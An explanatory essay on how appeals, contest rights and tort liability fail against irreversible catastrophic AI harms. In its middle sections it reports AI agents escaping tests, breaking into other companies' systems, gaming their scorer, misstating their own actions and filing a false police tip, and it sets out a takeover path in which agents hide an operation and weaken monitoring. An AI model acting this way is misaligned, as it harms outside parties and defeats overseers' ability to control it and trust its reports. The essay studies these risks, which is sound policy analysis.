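# Irreversible catastrophic AI harms and the limits of after-the-fact legal remedies

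## How do appeals and lawsuits deal with harm from AI?

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job, a flat or medical treatment. The law deals with bad decisions mostly through after-the-fact remedies, which begin once a decision or harm has occurred. The person affected can appeal, ask for a human to review the decision, or sue. An ex ante obligation is a legal duty that applies before any harm, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it.

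The difference in timing matters because some people who study AI think it could do far worse than refuse a loan. They usually give the examples of mass death and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. After such an event, there might be nobody left to hear an appeal, and no amount of money might be enough to repair the harm. Some conclude that the law has to act earlier. Whether they are right depends partly on how appeals and lawsuits work in ordinary cases, and on which parts of those processes would fail in a catastrophe.

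### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a car loan in February 2027. The lender's software scores her on her income, debts and payment history, and the lender rejects her because her score is below its cut-off. One of the debts in her file belongs to a stranger with the same name.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, among other fields, from 1 January 2027. The lender must already have posted a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must also give her a plain account of the decision and the software's part in it, a way to ask which data the software used and where they came from, and an explanation of her rights. (A notice already required by federal credit law can serve if it contains the same information.) She asks for her data, finds the stranger's debt and has the lender correct the error. Then she asks for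 a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and may not simply default to the software's output. He sees that the debt is not hers, and the lender grants the loan.

Say that in the weeks in between, she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate and paid $300 more than she should have. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Colorado act, so it gives her no new right to sue for the $300. But it doesn't affect her existing claims, including those under consumer protection, anti-discrimination and product liability law. If one of those claims fits her case, or if the lender pays her without a lawsuit, she ends up roughly where she would have been without the mistake.

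### The right to contest a decision

The human review in this story is an example of a contest right, which is a person's right to challenge an automated decision about them and have a human review it. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that people have a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or other significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

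Article 22(3) of the GDPR, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, sets conditions on the contract and consent exceptions. The data controller (the organisation responsible for the data) must take suitable steps to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to have someone at the organisation step in, give their own side of the case and challenge the outcome. If a law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards.

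The EU's top court first interpreted Article 22 in a dispute over a loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A German bank had refused credit to a woman identified as OQ. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, the bank acted on a score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency, and the court held that producing such a score falls under Article 22(1) when lenders rely on it heavily. Otherwise, the agency could say that it made no decision, and the bank could say that its own staff did. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) shows that the German court's questions arrived on 15 October 2021 and the judgment came on 7 December 2023, almost 26 months later, which is a tolerable delay in a dispute over a credit score.

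The original wording of Article 22 is still the law, but it may change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the package would turn the article from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

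Colorado legislators passed a broad AI act with a right of appeal in 2024, but replaced it before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the pressure on the original act: the AI company xAI sued, the state attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the case was pending, and President Trump singled the act out in an executive order against state AI laws. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

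The new act keeps remedies for people who have received an adverse decision but drops most of the preventive measures the old act would have required. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the dropped requirements include mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Relying on remedies instead of prevention is easiest to defend where someone can reverse a wrong decision, as the Denver lender did.

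The Colorado right is limited even as an after-the-fact remedy. The company must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. The applicant can correct false facts in her file but cannot demand correction of a score or a prediction. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The privacy group EPIC complains that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt.

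The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He noted that the October draft kept the January date, with only a promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of early December 2026, then, nobody has used the right. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that they go further because, with some exceptions, businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

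### Negligence, strict liability and what damages are for

An appeal can reverse a decision, but it does little for someone a machine has already injured. That person can sue under tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract. The two most relevant standards of liability are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the claimant has to show what the defendant should have done differently. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. US courts apply it to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, among other things.

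In a made-up case, a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a robot badly injures a pedestrian, at a cost of $5 million, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. A better sensor would cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 500, reducing the expected harm to $10,000. The sensor is worth buying because it prevents $40,000 of expected harm a year for $20,000.

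The company buys the sensor under either rule. Under strict liability it pays for every injury, and the sensor costs less than the injuries it prevents. Under negligence, a court would probably find it unreasonable to go without one. The rules differ on who pays if the remaining 1 in 500 chance of an accident comes about. A company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so the pedestrian bears the loss. Under strict liability the company pays for that accident too, so it has a reason to look for further precautions that no court has thought of, or to run fewer robots.

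The money has two jobs. One is compensation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that ordinary damages aim to make the victim whole: in theory, indifferent between suffering the injury with the payment and never suffering it at all. The other job is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. (Legal scholars name further purposes, such as correcting a wrong and deciding who should carry a risk, but the argument about catastrophe turns mainly on these two.)

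The threat of a judgment can change what a company does years before a court acts. A robot company that could be sued for injuries has a reason to buy a safety sensor before anyone gets hurt, and if the sensor works, there may never be an accident or a lawsuit. To refute the case for liability in an AI catastrophe, a critic therefore has to show both that no court could compensate the victims and that the prospect of damages would not have made the developer careful enough to avoid the disaster.

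Compensating victims and deterring harm do not always go together. A public fund, like those some countries run for vaccine injuries, can compensate victims without giving the party that caused the harm any new reason to be careful. An award for a death can deter other companies from being careless, although it does nothing for the person who died.

### Five assumptions

The Denver applicant got her loan, and perhaps her $300, because several conditions were met that nobody in the story had to think about. Ordinary lawsuits depend on the same conditions.

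1. Someone notices the harm in time. The applicant heard of the refusal within 30 days, while she still wanted the car.
2. A claimant and a working court remain. She was alive and able to complain, and Colorado still had an attorney general and judges.
3. Somebody can undo the loss or put a price on it. The lender could grant the loan after all, and the extra interest came to a definite sum.
4. Somebody can trace the cause to a defendant. There was one lender and one wrong entry in one file.
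5. The defendant can pay. Any lender has $300. A defendant that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a larger award means little to it.

AI strains liability law even when the harm is well short of catastrophic. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that this law presumes fairly stable technologies, traceable chains of cause and identifiable human agents, and that AI systems fit none of these well. In one of her examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm is easier to sue, and the American company's responsibility is unsettled. Colorado's new act addresses a small, domestic version of this problem. In discrimination suits over automated decisions, it has courts divide fault between the software's developer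 and the business using it, according to the share each one bears.

Tran makes a stronger claim about catastrophic harms, arguing that they would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate or remedy them. Weil wants to use liability against AI risk, but he concedes that some harms are "practically non-compensable" because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment. These include human extinction and any disruption bad enough to stop the legal system from functioning. He proposes changing the law of damages rather than giving up on lawsuits.

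Tran thinks research on responsible AI already focuses too much on prevention. Some harms appear only once a system is in use, so no list of risks drawn up in advance can be complete, and someone has to decide who pays when prevention fails. She looks to models such as strict liability and pooled compensation funds. Her argument is a fair warning against replacing remedies with ex ante obligations, but it is weaker for harms that leave nobody to compensate.

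Compensation requires all five assumptions to be true after the harm, whereas deterrence requires the company to believe, while it is still choosing how careful to be, that it would have to pay. A developer that expects a disaster to destroy the courts, or to cause damages many times greater than it could pay, has little reason to fear a judgment for that disaster. But the same carelessness might be much more likely to cause small accidents, with living claimants and damages the developer can afford. Fear of those lawsuits could still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, to the extent that precautions against small accidents also work against large ones, which they may not.

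### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Writers on AI risk often use "irreversible" and "catastrophic" together, but the words mean different things. An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo, or that would take an unrealistic amount of money or time to undo. A catastrophic harm is one of very large scale, and statutes set their own thresholds for it in deaths or money. Mass death is both irreversible and catastrophic, while a delivery robot that kills one pedestrian causes irreversible harm that isn't catastrophic. If a software failure wiped $50 billion from customers' bank accounts, many people would call that a catastrophe, but the banks could restore the balances as long as good records survived.

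Courts regularly deal with deaths like the pedestrian's, and because they cannot bring anyone back, they award money. When Weil's interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned that US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, Weil replied that tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, mainly because tort law leaves out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. He considers this a quirk that needs fixing. If he is right, companies pay too little for the deaths they cause and therefore take too little care. A legislature could fix that by increasing the damages.

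So irreversibility alone does not rule out liability. When one person dies, relatives notice, a court is open, typical award amounts are known, and there is often a solvent company to sue. The argument against relying on lawsuits holds only if the harm is permanent and also large enough to leave no claimants, no working court or no money for damages, and if the threat of paying damages would have had too little effect on the developer beforehand.

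## Could an AI harm leave no time for review?

An appeal takes weeks and a lawsuit can take years. That is fast enough for a refused loan, because the applicant and the court will still be there when the decision comes. Critics of after-the-fact remedies worry about harms that would be permanent by the time anyone investigated them. People argued about such harms mostly with thought experiments until July 2026, when an incident at OpenAI provided some evidence. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, escaped from a test there and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI took about a week to find out that it was responsible.

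### Four routes to permanent harm

People who warn of permanent harm from AI have several different events in mind, and the law would fail differently in each.

Mass death is the most obvious example. Suppose an AI system helped a small group carry out an attack that killed a million people in a large country. The courts would still be open, and relatives could sue. But at the roughly $10 million that US regulators put on a life, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which no company could pay. If the attack killed nearly everyone or destroyed the state, there would be no one to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it.

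Another route is the release of something that nobody can recall, such as a pathogen. In 1977 an influenza virus began to spread that was nearly identical to strains from decades earlier. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, concluded that the match was too close for a natural origin to be likely. They could not establish whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. The virus circulated until 2009. Many possible claimants were alive and the courts were working, but nobody could prove who was responsible, and no judgment could have undone the release.

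A court could have plenty of time to review a release of model weights and still be unable to get them back. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to drop its safeguards. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A judge could have told Meta to stop sharing them, but no order would have reached every copy. LLaMA was too weak to do much damage. If someone used a far more capable leaked model to kill people, the victims' families would have to trace the harm through whoever leaked the weights, whoever altered them and whoever used them, and the person who used them might have no money to pay damages.

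Sudden loss of control is the scenario most specific to AI. The standard reference is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to Inside Privacy's law-firm summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown.

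If a system could evade oversight, nobody might notice the harm in time. If it could also resist shutdown, courts would lose their power over it even if they stayed open. A judge could order the developer to switch the system off, but it would keep running however willing the developer was to obey.

Experts' views on how likely this is vary widely, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the variation may come from differing definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control to cover a different range of outcomes, so two forecasters can give different odds without disagreeing about any fact. But experts also disagree about whether future systems will have those three abilities, and whether they would use them against the people running them.

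Humans could also lose their influence slowly, without any attack or escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people leverage, because they can strike, quit, refuse an order or vote with some hope of getting their way. If AI systems come to do most of that work more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less, and people will have less leverage. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to please their taxpayers.

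They also think the losses would reinforce each other, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden jump in AI abilities. A company that automates outcompetes one that doesn't, and it can spend the profits on political influence. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies then has a reason to write rules that suit them. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even if most wanted to.

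A lawyer could do very little about declining human influence on the economy. When a company replaces its accounts department or a ministry automates benefit claims, the change is usually legal and often useful. A dismissed accountant might have a claim for unpaid notice, and a refused claimant might get a human review. Neither could sue over the wider decline, because no single defendant caused it, it happened on no particular date, and nobody could calculate the damages. Rights to contest automated decisions might slow the decline slightly by keeping some people in posts where they have the authority to overrule a machine, but legislators did not design them for that.

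### The one-attempt argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. People handle most dangers this way, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and learning from it. Humanity's institutions and habits developed through experience with dangers that most people survived, such as accidents, epidemics and wars, so he thought it unsafe to rely on them for this kind of risk. He concluded that people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. Tort law is one of the institutions that developed through experience, as judges worked out what counts as reasonable care case by case, from accidents that had already happened.

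In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk more fully, as one that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. This includes futures in which people survive but are stuck with something terrible. The survivors could learn from the mistake but couldn't use what they had learned. Gradual disempowerment belongs in this group if it is permanent.

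Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, add a reason specific to AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) grants that developers can run as many experiments as they like on systems too weak to overpower them. But the resulting methods have to work on the first attempt with a system strong enough to do so, and that system will differ from its predecessors in ways that nobody has been able to test. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground but can't reach the probe to repair it in flight, and they have lost probes to faults that the ground tests missed.

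A clean safety record would offer little reassurance about a technology that could end civilisation. Suppose the chance of that happening is 1 in 200 each year. After ten years there is a 95% chance that nothing has happened, and by then people may well have concluded that the technology is safe. Over a century, the chance of disaster is about 39%. The company with the delivery robots can learn from injuries caused by its own robots and its rivals', as can the courts that hear the cases, but anyone who examines the record of the civilisation-ending technology will find no disaster to learn from.

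The argument defeats after-the-fact remedies only if three things are true of the harm. First, it must pass the point of recovery before anyone acts. Otherwise, somebody can step in while there is still something to save. Second, people must not have already learned from a smaller harm. Otherwise, courts and companies can learn from cases that leave the victims alive and the defendant solvent. Third, the harm must be impossible to reverse. Otherwise, it is an ordinary wrong on a very large scale. The incidents of 2026 bear on all three conditions.

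### Late discoveries in 2026

The July breach began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, which OpenAI had not intended them to have, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

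The following dates come from OpenAI's own investigation, as summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, thirteen days after the main attack began and eight days after its peak ended. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relayed the news agency's finding that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed it.

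The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and into a user's account on a service that OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. That intrusion started on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

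OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, some of the organisations first learned of the intrusions when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. The law firm also noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic held the main evidence about the harm they had caused. An outsider who wanted to sue would have struggled to trace the cause without their help.

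Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company's first search missed a fourth intrusion, which dated from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

In October Anthropic disclosed a further batch of incidents. In one, late on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

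Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, told the police on 7 October, and published its report two days after that. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Incidents in the same batch also affected the White House and other US government agencies. Anthropic said that the newly disclosed incidents had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for Philadelphia, where the police system treated the tip as spam and no homicide investigator received it.

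These cases support the claim that people find out late, but less strongly than the longest delays suggest. A tip in a spam folder can go unnoticed for months because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. If an AI system had blacked out Philadelphia, the police would have noticed within minutes. For a catastrophe, the length of the delay matters less than whether people find out in time to prevent the worst of it. Hugging Face found out in time to contain the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't.

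Still, the agents did most of their damage in less than a week, while the EU's top court took almost 26 months to answer the questions in the dispute over OQ's credit score. Courts can act much faster in an emergency, but only if somebody knows about it and brings it to them. Inside Privacy lists a related concern from the international report, that agents' greater autonomy gives people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. None of the systems in these incidents did anything permanent to the outside world, and the incidents don't show whether a more capable system could do so in a week.

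### Warnings, and what people do with them

The same incidents suggest that warnings would precede a catastrophe. METR has recorded 44 cases in which AI agents built by leading companies went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Misuse has produced warnings too. A witness at the Senate hearing described an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

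The Hugging Face breach was a near miss, meaning a limited and compensable harm that reveals the risk of a far larger one. Hugging Face still exists and can sue. In response to the breach, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, delayed the release of its next model, Astra, tightened its monitoring, and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Anthropic switched off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and a nonprofit sued the company. An optimist can say that trial and error is working, because the error was small and the companies responsible are fixing it.

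A pessimist can conclude from the same fortnight that OpenAI was lucky. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, took that view before the senators. "These are our warning shots," he said. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Both readings fit the facts. They agree that the harm was small and discovered late, but differ over whether the next failure will also be small.

AI systems improve in steps, which is one reason to expect further warnings. If dangerous abilities and tendencies grow over several generations of models, clumsy failures should come before competent ones and greatly outnumber them. The record so far fits this pattern. The standard reply is the "treacherous turn" described in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). A system that aims at something its developers would not allow, and can tell it would be caught, has a reason to behave well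 until it is strong enough to succeed. On this account, visible failures come from systems that are bad at hiding or have no need to hide. A fall in reported incidents might then mean that models had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection.

The July transcripts contain some evidence on whether agents hide their actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists what she had got wrong beforehand in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the software that would score them. Cotra had assumed they wanted the answers to their test, but they had already found a way to produce answers by cheating. The agents also worked on altering the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, the record misstated something an agent had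 done. The investigators found no case in which agents had successfully edited a record afterwards, but their data stopped on 13 July.

The agents were trying to get past an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they were not trying very hard to fool people. She expects that later agents easily could. In the path to catastrophe she describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the monitoring that might reveal it. They bring in newer and more capable models as the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the operation controls the development of future systems. If governments and armies depend on those systems by then, the agents could seize power.

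She judges the July incident to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. She suspects there may not be another warning as clear.

Cotra's "more than halfway" is a judgement that can't be checked against any scale. It deserves some weight because she read the transcripts and the evidence changed her mind. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier models will probably be capable of the first step, the hidden operation inside a company. This forecast is narrower than the claim a reader of her post doubted, that most of the ways to seize power would be available within six months. Every later step needs people to keep failing to notice, or to keep handing over work regardless, for much longer.

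OpenAI ignored several warnings before the main attack. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the company's network, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. The main attack started eleven days later. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, so the training had encouraged some of the behaviour that the company missed.

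This pattern is familiar in engineering. Before a seal failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had found damage to the same kind of seal on earlier flights. Managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights had returned safely. People can conclude from a near miss either that a system is dangerous or that they can keep taking the risk.

Competition makes it harder to take a warning seriously. At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that the United States would lose ground to China if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego replied that a government as controlling as China's was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. The day before, the heads of leading AI companies had met President Trump at the White House and signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". OpenAI has since released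 Astra and a successor. It may have fixed the problems first, but the delay lasted months at most. The senators and the public also see only the incidents that companies find and disclose. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are.

People may also heed a warning and prepare for the wrong thing. Health authorities learned from the SARS outbreak of 2003 to look for travellers with a fever, which worked reasonably well because people with SARS mostly passed it on after they were visibly ill. People with Covid-19 often passed it on before they had any symptoms. The lessons of July 2026 are mainly about isolating tests and watching what agents do, including the reasoning they write out. Those measures would help against another conspicuous breakout, but they would do nothing about a person who uses a leaked model to design a pathogen,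 or about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They might not help for long even against breakouts. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form that people could not fully understand, and that there was no reliable way yet to monitor such reasoning.

So the strong version of the premise, in which AI goes from harmless to catastrophic with no sign of trouble in between, is already false. But people might not act on the warnings they get, or the warnings might not concern the failure that eventually matters, and this weaker premise may be enough for the argument. It is also less fatalistic, because people can choose how to respond to a warning. A law can require a company to report an incident or stop a test. Courts can make developers learn from a near miss only if someone sues over it and wins enough to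 change the developers' behavior.

### Getting control back

How permanent the harm would be depends on which of the four routes it takes. Deaths are permanent, and extinction would leave no one alive to attempt a remedy.

The release of a pathogen or a model's weights leaves more room to respond. Even if nobody can recall what was released, it may still be possible to limit the damage, and preparing to do so is a policy in its own right. Smallpox killed people for centuries, but a worldwide vaccination campaign had eliminated it by 1980. A new pathogen would do less harm if vaccines and protective equipment arrived quickly. Leaked model weights stay as capable as they were, or improve a little as people adapt them, while the defenders' models keep getting better. A leaked model that is good at breaking into computers might therefore be most dangerous in its first months, before defenders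 have used better models to find and repair the same weaknesses. Catching up in this way is harder in biology, because updating software is much easier than protecting billions of people.

When people lose control of an AI, they may still be able to shut it down. OpenAI could do so in July because the agents were running on its own machines, and it wanted to stop them as soon as it knew. A commenter on Cotra's post reasonably asked why the tests hadn't run on computers with no internet connection. In Cotra's scenario, the company doesn't shut the system down because it hasn't noticed anything wrong. By the time it does, the system may also be running on other people's machines, or the company may be unable to operate without it. Whether anyone can reverse the harm from a loss of control therefore depends heavily on how soon they find out, and the record on that in 2026 was poor.

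Nearly every step of gradual disempowerment looks reversible when it happens. A company can hire people again, and a ministry can put officials back in charge of benefit claims. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a company that reverses course alone loses business to rivals that stay automated, and a country that does so falls behind its neighbours. Countries have solved this kind of problem before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though any single country would have gained by continuing to make them. But they had measurements of the ozone layer and a fairly small number of manufacturers to deal with. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their economy and government, which is partly why Kulveit and colleagues call for one.

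People would also keep their votes for much of the process, and they could use AI systems to see what was happening and organise against it. That makes it hard to believe the process would finish without serious resistance. The evidence for the slow route is still mostly theoretical. Of the four routes, it fits the phrase "no time for review" least well, because a legislature would probably have years to act. A court, however, can act only when someone brings a case, and it is hard to say who would have grounds for one.

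## Why might the threat of damages fail to prevent a catastrophe?

The threat of damages may make a developer more careful, even if the damages would come too late to help the victims. How well this works depends on how much the developer expects to pay. Economists who study the law have worked out fairly exactly when that amount is too small.

### Four factors

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules on four questions: whether the people creating a risk know more about it than the government does, whether they could pay for the harm, whether the victims would manage to sue them, and how much each system costs to run. He thought existing law was mostly sensible in leaving everyday accidents to lawsuits and using rules for serious hazards to health and the environment.

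Liability lets a frontier AI developer choose its own precautions. This is a good reason to use it, because the developer's staff built the model and have its test results, while officials would have to write rules for a system they understand less well, and the rules might be out of date within months. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a court can also look at the details of each case afterwards, so nobody has to predict everything that might go wrong.

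But a developer can know more than the government and still not know enough. OpenAI's staff, for instance, saw warning signs before the main attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for risks, because if it tests a model for dangerous abilities and finds some, its report may later help a claimant prove that it was careless. As one solution, van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document such risks, which would be an ex ante obligation.

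Running costs also seem to favour liability. A government has to pay inspectors every year, whereas a lawsuit costs money only after something has gone wrong, and a catastrophe may never happen. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspecting them need not cost much compared with the stakes. An agency with a budget of $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. (This leaves out what the rules would cost the companies, which could be far more.)

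Liability's two greatest weaknesses are that the developer might be unable to pay damages and that there might be no one able to sue it. Both reduce the amount a developer expects to pay.

### What a developer expects to pay

Under strict liability, a company can work out its expected payment for a possible disaster like this:

> expected payment = probability of harm × probability of being successfully sued × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

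Nobody can pay more in damages than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. He has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000, because he would lose the same amount either way. In another example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost other people billions. The company might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

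Suppose an AI developer could delay a model for extra testing, at a cost of $20 billion. The delay would cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm (a million deaths) from 2% to 1%. Society would save $100 billion in expectation, which is five times the cost. But the developer has only $1 trillion in assets, so even if the victims were certain to sue and win, the delay would cut its expected payment only from $20 billion to $10 billion. It would spend $20 billion to save $10 billion, so it would release the model without the delay.

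| | Expected loss without the delay | Expected loss with the delay | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Developer, if victims are certain to win | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Developer, if victims have a 30% chance of winning | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Developer, if no court survives | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A worse disaster would not change the developer's decision. If the harm were $100 trillion, the delay would be worth $1 trillion to society but still at most $10 billion to the developer.

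If victims could sue, though, the developer would pay up to $10 billion to halve the risk, and many useful precautions cost far less, such as disconnecting a test from the internet or stopping one when a security tool raises an alarm. So the threat of damages might well prevent a catastrophe that cheap precautions could avert. It is more likely to fail when safety requires something expensive, such as holding a model back for months while competitors release theirs.

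Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a defendant who escapes a lawsuit from one who can't pay, which economists used to treat as much the same problem. The difference affects what a legislature can do. If only a third of victims win, courts could triple the damages, which is one argument for punitive damages. But tripling them makes no difference if the developer would already lose everything it owns, or if no court survives to award them.

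The developer might be more willing to delay under negligence than under strict liability, where delaying only halves its expected payment. Under negligence, a developer that delays owes nothing if a court would regard the delay as part of reasonable care. Delaying would then save it the full $20 billion. The delay also costs $20 billion, so the developer would go ahead with it if it cost slightly less. Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is generally less severe under negligence, which weakens the case for strict liability for AI disasters. However, he assumed that courts know how much care is right, and they have little experience of deciding how long a developer should test a frontier model.

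In theory, being unable to pay full damages can even make a company too careful. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so that spending effectively costs it less. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can lead to excessive care only when precautions make an accident less likely, not when they only reduce its severity. In the AI example, the effect is small, reducing the real cost of the delay from $20 billion to $19.8 billion.

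### Evidence from polluters

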